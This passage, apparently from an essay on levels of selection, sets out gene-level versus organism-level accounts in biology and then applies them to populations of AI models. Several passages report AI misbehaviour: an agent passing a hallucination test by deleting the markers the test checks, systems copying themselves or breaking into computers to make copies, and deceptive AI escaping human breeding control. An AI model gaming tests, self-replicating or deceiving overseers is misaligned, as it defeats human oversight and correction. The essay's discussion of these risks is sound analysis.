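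His evidence comes from merging neural networks. He trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same task from different random starting weights. Their weights differed, partly because a network's internal units can be renumbered without changing what it does. Once he matched up the units, the networks merged with almost no loss. Networks that had learned conflicting labels for the same images merged badly even after matching. In 39 pairs of language models, merging tended to do more damage when the two models answered the same questions differently more often (a rank correlation of 0.45). The damage showed no detectable link to the distance between the two models' weight changes.

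This is good evidence that comparing the numbers in two files is a poor way to tell whether the models are alike in the ways that matter for merging. It does not show that conventions are inherited instead of weights, because in the six-generation experiment a child received its parent's conventions by receiving its parent's adapter.

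## When is a gene-level account only bookkeeping?

When two things always pass to offspring together, counting copies can't show which of them matters. A related problem arises with genes. Biologists can describe almost any evolutionary change as a change in how common the different versions of a gene are, but critics object that this is only bookkeeping. They argue that gene frequencies record the results of selection without explaining them, because the causes lie in what happened to whole organisms or groups.

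The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised an early version of this objection to gene-level accounts in a 1977 essay, "Caring Groups and Selfish Genes". As Godfrey-Smith recounts, Gould argued that natural selection acts on whole organisms and can't act on single genes, because that would require each gene to build its own separate part of the organism, and organisms don't develop that way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, defenders of the gene-level view replied that the debate should be about replicators, not vehicles.

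William Wimsatt made the charge of bookkeeping in a 1980 paper on reductionist research strategies, arguing that biologists can track evolution with gene frequencies even when selection doesn't act on genes. Gould later made the same argument. Elisabeth Lloyd notes in *Why the Gene Will Not Return* (2005) that George Williams came to agree with part of it. In 1992 Williams wrote that selection must always act on physical interactors, which he thought could range from molecules to ecosystems. He still called replicators the units of selection, because they last long enough to benefit from it.

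### Selection without any change in gene frequencies

Animals carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has two versions, or alleles, called A and a. An organism's genotype is then AA, Aa or aa. Suppose its fitness, meaning its chance of surviving to breed, is 0.8 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.2 for aa.

The sickle-cell allele follows this pattern in places with malaria. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, people with two have severe anemia, and people with none are more vulnerable to malaria.

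Suppose also that 80 percent of the alleles are A and that the organisms mate at random. The chance that an embryo receives two copies of A is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Out of 1,000 embryos, we would expect these numbers:

| Genotype | Embryos | Fitness | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 640 | 0.8 | 512 |
| Aa | 320 | 1 | 320 |
| aa | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 840 |

Now count alleles instead of organisms. The embryos carry 1,600 copies of A, and the survivors carry 1,344, which is 84 percent. The embryos carry 400 copies of a, and the survivors carry 336, which is also 84 percent. We get the same result by averaging each allele's fitness over the genotypes it can be in:

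- A: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.84
- a: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.84

The proportion of A therefore stays at 80 percent. If the survivors mate at random, the next generation again starts with 640, 320 and 40 embryos out of every 1,000, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. In every generation, a fifth of the AA organisms and four fifths of the aa organisms die young, while every Aa organism survives. But the two alleles have the same average fitness, so someone who looked only at those averages might conclude that there was no selection.

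### What Sober and Lewontin infer

Sober and Lewontin (1982), in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*, used cases of this kind against an argument from parsimony. Several biologists had pointed out that they could represent all evolution by natural selection with numbers attached to single genes, so they thought it simplest to suppose that all selection is for or against single genes. Sober and Lewontin objected that a number can be useful for calculation without describing a cause. In the example, organisms live or die according to their genotypes, and 0.84 is an average we calculate afterward.

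An allele's average fitness can also change with its frequency, even if the fitness of each genotype stays the same. If half of the alleles are A, the average is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for a, so A spreads. If 90 percent are A, the average is 0.82 for A and 0.92 for a, so A becomes rarer. An AA organism has a fitness of 0.8 in both populations.

The allele A doesn't have a consistent effect on survival. Replacing one a with A in an aa organism raises its chance of survival from 0.2 to 1, but the same replacement in an Aa organism lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Sober and Lewontin concluded that selection in such cases is for or against genotypes, not single alleles. Sober later defended a general principle that a cause must not help in some relevant circumstances and hurt in others.

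That principle seems too strict. A drug may cure one patient and kill another who is allergic to it, and it is a cause in both cases. The point about averages is stronger, but it depends on whether an average over different circumstances can describe a real causal power. If it can, nearly all causal explanation in evolution could be about genes. Godfrey-Smith says philosophers argued about this for a long time without agreeing.

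### The other allele as part of the environment

Dawkins had already suggested treating the other genes in a body as part of a gene's environment. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares them to "temperature, food, and predators, or companions". He made an exception for alternative alleles of the same gene, which he called deadly rivals. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher dropped this exception in "The Return of the Gene" (1988). They argued that an allele's environment also includes the allele it is paired with in the same body.

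In our example, 80 percent of alleles have A as their partner. With that partner, an A allele has a fitness of 0.8 and an a allele has a fitness of 1, so A has a disadvantage of 0.2. The other 20 percent have a as their partner. With that partner, an A allele has a fitness of 1 and an a allele has a fitness of 0.2, so A has an advantage of 0.8. The disadvantage is a quarter the size of the advantage but four times as common, so the two effects cancel (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8).

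This is a good reply to much of Sober and Lewontin's argument. On a gene-level account, we don't have to conclude that there is no selection at 80 percent, because we can describe two opposing processes. The effect of A is also consistent within each environment. We miss the selection only if we average the two environments before looking at them separately.

Sterelny and Kitcher went much further and held that every selection process has a fully adequate account that attributes the causes to genes, and that there is no one real target of selection. In 1990, they and the philosopher Kenneth Waters called the search for the real unit of selection "muddled metaphysics".

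### Translating between levels

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, worked out exactly how descriptions at two levels are related. They imagine individuals of two types, A and B, who form groups of size n, reproduce by copying, and then disperse. One description gives fitness only to individuals and treats the group as part of their environment. In a group with i members of type A, each A leaves α copies and each B leaves β copies. The other description gives fitness to the group. It uses the group's total output, π, and the share of that output that consists of A types, φ. The two are connected by simple formulas:

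π = iα + (n − i)β

φ = iα / π

We can also run the calculation backward and recover α and β from π and φ. One of their examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here the payoffs are numbers of offspring:

| Pair | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Pair's total | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 3 | – | 6 | All |
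| One of each | 0 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Two defectors | – | 1 | 2 | None |

The middle two columns describe individuals. With a cooperative partner, a defector leaves five offspring and a cooperator leaves three. With a defecting partner, a defector leaves one and a cooperator leaves none. Defecting is therefore always better for the individual. The last two columns describe pairs. Pairs with more cooperators leave more offspring, but in mixed pairs all the offspring are the defector's. Both descriptions lead to the prediction that defectors will take over if pairs form at random. If cooperators pair only with each other, they leave three offspring each while defectors leave one, so cooperators take over.

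Kerr and Godfrey-Smith point out that the two alleles in a genotype are also a group of two. The translation therefore applies to genes within organisms as well as organisms within groups. They recommend switching between the two descriptions because some facts are easier to see in one than in the other.

Their result doesn't answer the bookkeeping objection, because they explicitly leave aside whether group selection is a causal force. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson had already accepted that a description using only individual fitness can get the mathematics right, but they denied that it explains the evolution of altruism, because they thought it misrepresents the causes.

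### Lloyd's charge of borrowing

Lloyd thinks the gene-level account takes its causes from the levels it is supposed to replace. Sterelny and Kitcher calculate an allele's fitness as a weighted average of genotype fitnesses. In our example, we would have to find out how Aa organisms fare to know that A has a fitness of 1 when it is next to a. Lloyd thinks that calling this number the fitness of an allele in a certain environment renames it without identifying any new cause. She allows that scientists often revise their account of causes when they change the variables in a model. But they usually do so because they have new evidence, and the gene-level models contain none.

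Her main example is the t-allele in house mice, which Richard Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn studied around 1960. When a male has one copy, well over 80 percent of his sperm carry it, instead of the usual half. This should make the allele more common, while the sterility of males with two copies should make it less common. But even after Lewontin and Dunn allowed for both effects, the allele was rarer in wild populations than they expected.

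Lewontin and Dunn knew that house mice tend to breed in small groups, so they investigated whether whole groups were dying out. If every male in a group has two copies of the t-allele, the females there can't have offspring and the group goes extinct. They found that these extinctions had a substantial effect. Their model therefore includes selection among sperm, among mice and among groups.

Waters showed how to describe all of this at the level of genes. An allele's environment includes its partner allele, the sex of the body it is in, and the other mice in the group. Its overall fitness is its average fitness across these environments, weighted by how common each one is. Lloyd asks how Waters would know to include the group. He has to use the same methods for finding interactors that biologists use when they argue about levels of selection, an argument he and his colleagues had dismissed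 as quibbling.

She adds an argument from Lewontin that allele frequencies alone are not enough to predict what happens next, because we also need to know how the alleles are combined into genotypes. Suppose that 80 percent of the alleles in the earlier example are still A, but the organisms are so inbred that none of them is Aa. Then 80 percent of organisms are AA and 20 percent are aa. The average fitness is now 0.8 for A and 0.2 for a, and the proportion of A rises to about 94 percent in one generation. With random mating, it would have stayed at 80 percent.

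This is correct, but it doesn't favor the higher level as clearly as Lloyd suggests. In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's model, the group-level description also can't predict more than one generation ahead without a rule for how groups form. Lloyd herself says a model using only genotypes would fail too, because each generation's genotypes come from alleles that have separated and recombined. Lewontin's argument shows that biologists need information about both levels.

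A cause can be real even if we learn about it by studying something larger. A mechanic may have to run the whole engine to find out what a part does, but the part still does it. Lloyd's argument is more successful against the claim that the gene-level account is an independent rival. If the model still includes the effects of organisms and groups under other names, nobody can use it to show that organisms and groups don't matter.

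### Okasha on by-products

In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Samir Okasha asks whether an apparent effect of selection at one level is only a by-product of selection at another. Asking this makes the disagreement easier to settle in particular cases.

Suppose fast deer leave three offspring each and slow deer leave one, whichever herd they live in. A herd of three fast deer and one slow deer leaves ten offspring, while a herd of one fast deer and three slow deer leaves six. This difference is a by-product of selection on individual deer, because no deer gains anything from being in a faster herd. But if slow deer survived better in fast herds than in slow ones, the herd itself would affect survival.

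By-products can also occur at the lower level. When half of the alleles in the earlier example are A, A has an average fitness of 0.9 and a has 0.6. But the two alleles in an Aa organism survive or die together, and each is equally likely to pass to each offspring. If we use the Price equation to separate differences between organisms from differences within them, all of A's advantage comes from differences between organisms. By Okasha's reasoning, the apparent selection on alleles is a by-product of selection on organisms.

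Okasha therefore distinguishes the process of genic selection from the gene's-eye view. Genic selection takes place when genes within one organism compete with each other. The gene's-eye view is a perspective on evolution that biologists can adopt whether or not genes compete in this way. The bookkeeping objection is about the mistake of inferring genic selection from the gene's-eye view without further evidence.

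By-products aren't always easy to detect. One common method, contextual analysis, tests whether an individual's group still affects its fitness after we account for its own traits. This gives the right answer for the deer. But suppose food limits every herd to exactly eight offspring. A fast deer would then leave more offspring in a slow herd, where its competitors are weaker. Contextual analysis would show an effect of the herd, and so apparently selection on herds, even though every herd produces the same number of offspring. Researchers therefore have to decide what they mean by selection at a level before they can use the statistics to detect it.

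### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

The strongest cases for gene-level explanation are selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread even though they don't benefit the organism and may harm it. Segregation distorters, such as the t-allele, spread by getting into more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm.

A hypothetical distorter, D, reaches 80 percent of a carrier's eggs or sperm but reduces the carrier's chance of survival by 10 percent. While D is rare, nearly every carrier has just one copy. If inheritance were fair, D would reach 50 percent of the eggs or sperm, and its numbers relative to the normal allele would fall by 10 percent each generation until it disappeared. Reaching 80 percent instead multiplies its success by 1.6, so while D is rare its relative numbers grow by a factor of 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 each generation, and it spreads.

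We can't explain this by the organisms' success alone, because carriers do worse than other organisms. We also have to know that D does better than its partner inside the same body. In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's terms, D is half of the pair but has a share of 0.8.

Jumping genes, such as LINE transposons, spread by multiplying within a genome. If a transposon often goes from one copy to two before the organism reproduces, while the surrounding genes remain at one, it can become more common even if each insertion does a little damage. But a transposon that kills its host before the host can reproduce is lost as well.

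Critics of gene-level selection can accept these examples. According to Lloyd, Hull's term "interactor" includes genes that distort their own inheritance, because they interact with their environment directly. Dawkins's term "vehicle" doesn't cover them, because he defined vehicles as things that replicators build. In these cases the gene is both replicator and interactor, so the gene-level account describes a cause as well as a result.

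Even then, the gene-level process may be only part of the explanation. The bias in sperm explains why the t-allele can spread at all, but we also need sterile males and extinct groups to explain why it isn't more common.

The evolutionary biologist J. Arvid Ågren reviews the dispute in *The Gene's-Eye View of Evolution* (2021) and defends the gene's-eye view as a productive way of thinking about evolution, though not the only legitimate one. He studies selfish genetic elements himself and regards research on them as one of the view's main achievements. His position is more modest than the one Sterelny and Kitcher took in 1988.

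The mathematics in this dispute has become less controversial. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, reports that many experts now think evolutionary accounting can be done at any level. Kin selection explains altruism by its benefits to relatives, while multilevel selection explains it by competition within and between groups. Many experts consider the two mathematically equivalent, but their supporters still disagree about which level adaptations belong to.

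### A test based on shared fate

A possible test, inferred from these cases, is whether the replicators within one interactor can differ in success. If they can, a replicator account explains more than an account of interactors, but it explains little more if they always succeed or fail with the interactor.

Segregation distorters and transposons pass the test easily. Bacteria that divide without exchanging genes are at the other extreme. Suppose one such bacterium has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic and another that does nothing. If a doctor uses the antibiotic, the bacterium's descendants will take over, and both mutations will become common at the same rate. We can't tell from the gene frequencies which mutation was responsible. To find out, someone would have to test each mutation in a bacterium that lacks the other.

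Ordinary genes in sexual species are in between. Two genes in the same body usually have equal chances of reaching a given offspring, but an offspring can inherit one without the other. Over many generations, a useful gene can spread while a harmful gene that started out in the same body disappears. A gene-level account is valuable here because it identifies the inherited difference that lasted. To explain why it lasted, biologists still have to study how the gene affected the organisms that carried it.

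## How do population-level accounts describe AI models?

Biologists can study selection without first deciding what the replicators are. They count the organisms, record how they differ, and see which leave more offspring. A population-level account of AI likewise explains change in models by variation, inheritance and differing success. It leaves open whether weights, recipes or something else carries the inheritance.

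Anyone giving a population-level account has to decide what belongs to the population, how to count its members, which traits to follow, what makes one member the parent of another, and what counts as success. The answers are mostly obvious for rabbits in a field, but for AI models they are choices, and different choices can reverse the result.

### What to count

Suppose half the models on a market are small and half are large. Over a year, hobbyists fine-tune the small ones because it is cheap. Businesses deploy equal numbers of small and large models, but the large ones attract more users, so businesses must run more copies of them.

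| What we count | January (small / large) | December (small / large) | Small models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 50 / 50 | 150 / 50 | Rises from 50% to 75% |
| Deployments | 1,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 | Stays at 50% |
| Instances | 10,000 / 10,000 | 20,000 / 60,000 | Falls from 50% to 25% |

All three counts are correct. The checkpoint count is useful for knowing what developers can build on next year, and the instance count is useful for knowing which models people are using now.

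What counts as a parent also depends on whether the population consists of checkpoints, instances or deployments. A fine-tuned checkpoint's parent is an earlier checkpoint. A server starts each instance from a weight file, so instances are children of that file and have no children of their own. A deployment can continue with a checkpoint from a different lineage, as when a bank moves its assistant to another company's model but keeps the instructions and tools.

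Success is just as hard to define. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The most downloaded model was a filter that detects explicit images, but developers had made the most new models from FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Which of the two was more successful depends on whether every downloaded copy counts as an offspring or only new checkpoints do.

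The population could also consist of something other than models, such as the pairs of humans and AI devices considered in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023). A pair's success would then depend on how many children the human has, regardless of how many times the AI is copied.

### Whole models as the organisms

In *Task Ecologies*, Giulio Valentino Dalla Riva takes whole trained models and their lineages as the units. A lineage is a model and the successors developers make from it. He treats training as development, not evolution. Fitness is a model's performance across many tests. Reproduction includes fine-tuning, distillation and training the next generation. Mutations are changes to the architecture, the data or the later stages of training.

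The inherited trait Dalla Riva follows is a model's encoding, his term for which situations the model treats as different. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, and the next word is always "yes" in one and always "no" in the other. A model that can't tell them apart has to give each word a probability of one half, which adds one bit of prediction error every time. If the next word had the same probabilities in both situations, merging them would add no error. Dalla Riva proves that, in general, a model can reach the lowest possible error on its training text only if it distinguishes every pair of situations that have different next-word probabilities in that text.

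Two files with quite different numbers can have the same encoding, and in his account they would then be the same variant. He says that developers' models form a Darwinian population under four conditions:

- New models inherit substantial structure from their parents, which may be weights, architecture, training recipe, dataset or tokenizer (the program that splits text into fragments).
- Lineages differ in their encodings because of changes that they pass on.
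- The better a model does in deployment, the more likely developers are to keep it, copy it or build on it.
- Success depends on the performance of the whole model across its tasks.

The "or" in the first condition makes it very easy to meet. If every company uses nearly the same architecture, every new model inherits it, but this doesn't make a model more like its own parent than like other models' parents. Lewontin's conditions require that extra resemblance in the trait under selection. Someone would have to show that models tend to share their parents' encodings in particular, which a shared architecture doesn't guarantee.

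Dalla Riva also explains why selection among models could favor abilities that training on ordinary text neglects. The validity of a long proof may have little effect on the next word, so a model under pressure to stay simple may ignore it. Customers care whether proofs are valid, so developers may keep the models that can distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, or add training that teaches models to do this.

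He tested this with tiny language models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The training recipes differed in how much of the code still had its brackets. Models that never saw brackets couldn't distinguish real code from code with its brackets shuffled, and scored about zero. The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. He then ran a population for 25 generations in which models that did better on this test were more likely to become parents. The trait that spread was the share of code with brackets, a number in the training recipe, and its average rose from 47 to 89 percent.

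Dalla Riva chose the test and the rule for picking parents, so the experiment shows what happens when his conditions hold, not that they hold in the AI industry. He says his stronger assumptions suit tiny laboratory populations better than commercial markets. To predict where a population is heading, for example, he assumes that a model's success doesn't depend on which other models are around, and that the tasks stay roughly the same for a while. He is less worried that engineers make changes on purpose and borrow techniques from each other, because he thinks this usually speeds up the search without changing where it leads.

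### When a lineage can learn

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much difference such directed change could make. In their mathematical model, every individual chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. If all the members of a lineage chose the likelier action, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed. In the long run, a lineage does best if its members choose each action as often as it succeeds, so 60 percent of them should choose an action that succeeds 60 percent of the time.

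They start with a change in the environment. An action that used to succeed 40 percent of the time now succeeds 60 percent of the time. One lineage already behaves in the new way, and the other still behaves in the old way. How far the population is from the best behavior is then a simple product:

population's error = (share of the old lineage) × (error of the old lineage)

Selection reduces a population's average error by making the old lineage rarer, while learning reduces the lineage's own error by changing what its members inherit. If the old lineage makes up 90 percent of the population and is off by 20 percentage points, and the rest has no error, the population is off by 18 points on average. Halving either the lineage's share or its error reduces this to 9 points. The Price equation separates selection from transmission in a similar way.

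Lo and Zhao measure the cost of the wrong behavior by the growth it loses:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the chance that the action succeeds and f is the proportion of the lineage that chooses it. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, R is about 0.081, so the old lineage grows roughly 8 percent more slowly per generation than it could.

The comparison covers three ways of adapting. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behavior is fixed and only the lineages' shares of the population change. In Lamarckian evolution, the old lineage also learns, and in the main example it reduces its remaining error by a tenth each generation. In agent-directed evolution, the old lineage first creates variants of itself, each of which removes a random fraction of the error, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case. The table gives the average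 number of generations until the lost growth falls to a given fraction of its starting value, when only one individual in 10,000 has the right behavior at the start.

| Lost growth remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behavior starts out rare. If nobody had it, selection could do nothing, since the model doesn't include mutation. But learning isn't always faster. If the old lineage closes only 1 percent of its error per generation, the population takes 223 generations to reach the 1 percent mark. That is longer than with selection alone, because a lineage that improves a little is harder to replace.

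These figures follow from the values Lo and Zhao chose and don't measure any real AI system. But they show that when members of a population learn and pass on what they learn, selection may explain only a small part of the improvement. Gilestro's results are consistent with this, since his lineages of fine-tuned models ended up almost equally accurate with and without selection.

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. The old lineage moves toward that target as quickly as it would toward the right one, and more variants only get it there sooner. Their example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

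In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake because the lineage with the right behavior outgrows the other, but this can be very slow. If the evaluator aims at 50 percent instead of 60, the better lineage's advantage shrinks to about 0.020 per generation, a quarter of what it was at the start.

That reassurance holds only if the behavior that spreads best is also the behavior people want. Hendrycks worries about cases where it isn't. If flattering models sell best, market selection won't correct an evaluator that rewards flattery.

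### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues drew family trees of models on Hugging Face, where developers can record which model they started from. The tree for one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 147 members in five generations. IBM's original had eighteen children. Thirteen were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned versions, had children of their own.

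To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions, not their weights or behavior. Each model has a record of details such as its license, task and languages. The researchers turned each record into a list of word counts, counted rare words more heavily, and calculated how similar the lists were. They also compared model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models chosen at random, as we would expect if traits pass from parent to child.

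However, two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child keeps 90 percent of its parent's traits and loses the rest at random, two siblings will share only about 81 percent. The siblings must therefore have changed in the same direction. For example, a parent might list ten languages while both of its children list only English.

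Some of this may be a matter of record-keeping. A fine-tuned model has a tag that names the model it came from, so siblings can share a tag that their parent lacks. Software also writes some of the model cards, which would make siblings' cards more alike. But the individual traits changed direction consistently too:

| Trait | Direction of change | How common |
|---|---|---|
| License | From restrictive or commercial to permissive, or to licenses that keep later versions open | Changed in 15% of parent–child pairs |
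| Languages | From many to one or a few, usually English | Most large families start from a multilingual model |
| Model card | Shorter and more often automatic | Parent's card about twice as long as the child's |
| Task | From basic processing toward generating text, then classifying | Changed in 23% of parent–child pairs |

Some of the new licenses may violate the terms of the old ones. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the changes are responses to market pressures and the habits of open-source developers.

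These are changes between parent and child, but selection requires some models to have more children than others because of their traits. Suppose 100 multilingual models each have one child, and every child supports only English. The population of children is then entirely English-only, even though no parent had more children than any other. To find selection in the Hugging Face data, someone would have to check whether, for instance, models with permissive licenses have more descendants than similar models without them.

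The study also provides little evidence about weights. Developers pass on a license by copying it into the new record, and changing the license doesn't alter the weights.

### Are AI models a marginal case?

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book gives a way to judge how closely a population like this one resembles the standard examples of natural selection. Almost any population with variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction meets what he calls the minimal concept. In paradigm cases, selection can also build complicated new adaptations, such as eyes. Marginal cases meet the conditions only roughly. He describes several features that vary by degree, including the five below. Applying them to AI is an inference.

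| Feature | Question | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How reliably do traits pass on? | Exactly in file copies, very unevenly in distillation |
| Variation | How much do members differ? | A great deal, though many descend from a few base models |
| Continuity | Do small changes have small effects on success? | Often in fine-tuning, seldom in Hintze's self-copying programs |
| Competition | Does one member's success reduce another's? | Yes for customers and computers, hardly at all for disk space |
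| Intrinsic causes | Does success depend on the members' own traits? | Partly, but also on price, publicity and the company's name |

In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use this framework to argue against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can satisfy the minimal definition of natural selection, but they argue that the more that intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles the paradigm cases. Developers design new variants instead of waiting for accidental ones, borrow ideas from unrelated models, and decide which models to copy.

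Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems with domestication. Wolves became dogs because people let the tamer animals breed. Developers can likewise choose AI systems that are docile and obedient, and even fierce competition between companies needn't favor selfish systems if customers don't want them. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

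The point about design is a good explanation of why AI improves. When engineers work out how to make a model better at mathematics, their work explains the new ability, and selection explains at most why it lasted. Lo and Zhao's results are consistent with this. But design and borrowing don't make the outcome safer by themselves. If Dalla Riva is right, they bring a population to the same outcome sooner, which is bad if the tests or the market reward something harmful. The reassuring part of the argument is that people control the copying.

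### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*. They contrast breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, with ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to Stuff, a South African technology site, they accept that catastrophe is less likely as long as people keep a breeder's control. Boudry notes in Quillette that both sides also think the debate about AI risk focuses too much on whether AI reaches human level.

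They disagree about how long the control will last. In their reply to Boudry's published response, "Domesticated, not feral", Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their behavior and can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but the model will do it about 100 times in a million tasks. Müller and colleagues add that the most useful systems may be harder to control. Ordinary breeding has had similar problems, such as bulldogs that were bred for flat faces and struggle to breathe.

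They also describe how breeding could turn into an ecosystem. An AI system that deceives people gains influence over them, which it could use to acquire new abilities, including making copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to make copies. Stuff reports that they also suggest a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find and add the code. If so, directed variation and borrowing would help a feral system as much as they help developers.

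Müller and colleagues concede that the self-copying in these experiments isn't a result of evolution. Exact copying alone wouldn't start much evolution either, because escaped copies would need a way to change without breaking. The experiments make human control look less secure, but they don't show that an ecosystem is close. Müller and colleagues rely partly on the precautionary principle, which says we shouldn't wait for certainty before acting against serious threats. That is a reason to act early even if Boudry is right about the timing.

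In practice, it may be hard to tell which scenario we are in. For example, a company's AI agent might start new copies of itself whenever there is more work, while a manager approves only the monthly bill. The manager could stop the copying but doesn't choose which versions to copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether a model and the system around it together meet the conditions for evolution.

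### Who is the parent?

Population-level accounts still need a parent relation, which is hard to define when a model is distilled from several others. Suppose teacher A trains one student alone, while teachers B, C and D together train another. If we give every teacher full credit for its student, all four have one offspring and are equally fit. If we divide the credit equally among a student's teachers, A has one offspring and the others have a third each, so A is three times as fit. Whether these events count as selection for A's traits therefore depends on how we assign credit.

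Biologists can usually avoid the problem of dividing credit among parents because each parent in a sexual species contributes about half of the offspring's genes. No similar rule applies when several AI models teach another. We could divide the credit by how much training data each teacher supplied, but equal amounts of data may not produce equal inheritance. In the subliminal learning experiments, a teacher usually passed on far more of its traits through number sequences if it shared the student's base model.

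Existing work mostly avoids the question of how to divide credit for a new model among several parents. Dalla Riva counts distillation as reproduction but gives no rule for dividing the credit. Lo and Zhao assume that each lineage reproduces asexually. Laufer and colleagues leave merged models out of their measurements of resemblance because a model with two parents doesn't fit in a tree. They found, however, that merges were much rarer than other ways of making a new model.

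A student model might also learn French from one teacher and mathematics from another. We could then draw a separate family tree for each ability, much as biologists do for genes in a sexual species. Those trees would trace the ancestry of abilities, but the model as a whole would no longer have a single line of descent.

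## Do weight files explain anything that checkpoints and deployments leave out?

If a model's abilities can have separate family trees, the patterns of weights behind them might too. Whether it helps to follow these patterns, or even the files, depends on whether replicators inside one interactor can differ in success, which is the shared-fate test. The two versions of the weight-centered view get different results on this test, though applying it to AI models is an inference.

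### Files copied whole

Copying a checkpoint copies every number in it, so the file is like the genome of a bacterium that divides without exchanging genes. If one person reports that a replicator went from 1,000 copies to 5,000 and another reports that a checkpoint did, they have made the same count, and neither has explained why the number rose.

Some deployments use more than one weight file. Claude Fable is an Anthropic model with safeguards that stop it from answering certain risky requests. When Anthropic released version 5 in June 2026, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By November, Opus 4.8 still answered the blocked cybersecurity requests, but Opus 5 had replaced it for the ones about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and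 less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Whole files can pass the shared-fate test in a case like this. Someone who counted only deployments of Fable would miss the change, but it would show up in a record of which checkpoints each deployment used, and calling the checkpoints replicators adds nothing to that record.

### Patterns that leave their file

Patterns within the weights would explain something that checkpoints and deployments leave out if they spread separately from the rest of the file, which merging could allow. For example, developers might merge models X and Y many times, using a program that picks X's or Y's version of each layer at random. If X's twelfth layer improves arithmetic and the developers keep the 100 merged models that do best on an arithmetic test, 90 of them might have that layer, while each of X's other layers would appear in only about 50.

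None of the 100 models is a copy of X, so counting copies of X shows nothing. A family tree shows only that all 100 models have the same two parents. Tracking parts of files is the only way to see that the twelfth layer did better than the layers around it, much as a useful gene in a sexual species can outlast the body it arose in.

These numbers are invented, and real merges may seldom work this way, because the layer would have to work in a model it wasn't trained in. To show that patterns are replicators in this sense, researchers would have to find a pattern, track it through many merges, and check that it reached more descendants than other patterns from the same file.

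Distillation gives weaker support, because the trait we can observe spreading is a behavior. Turtel suggests that models could pass on traits by posting innocent-looking text online, which developers might later collect as training data. If so, a trait could become common after the model that wrote the text had disappeared. Subliminal learning makes this conceivable. But even if it happened on a large scale, we would need to explain how behaviors spread, and the weights behind a behavior might differ between models.

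### A file that wins by being in the right place

In the next example, also invented, a tally by file records a change correctly but suggests the wrong cause. Two weight files, W1 and W2, start the year with 100 instances each. Some instances handle chat and the others handle coding.

| | Chat | Coding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 90 → 180 (2.0-fold) | 10 → 12 (1.2-fold) | 100 → 192 |
| W2 | 10 → 22 (2.2-fold) | 90 → 135 (1.5-fold) | 100 → 157 |

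W2 grew faster than W1 in both chat and coding, but W1 finished with more instances because 90 percent of its instances were in chat. Chat grew faster than coding whichever file people used. If both files had started with 50 instances in each setting, W2 would have finished with 185 instances and W1 with 160.

W2's share of chat rises from 10 percent to about 11, and its share of coding from 90 percent to about 92, but its share of all instances falls from 50 percent to 45. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

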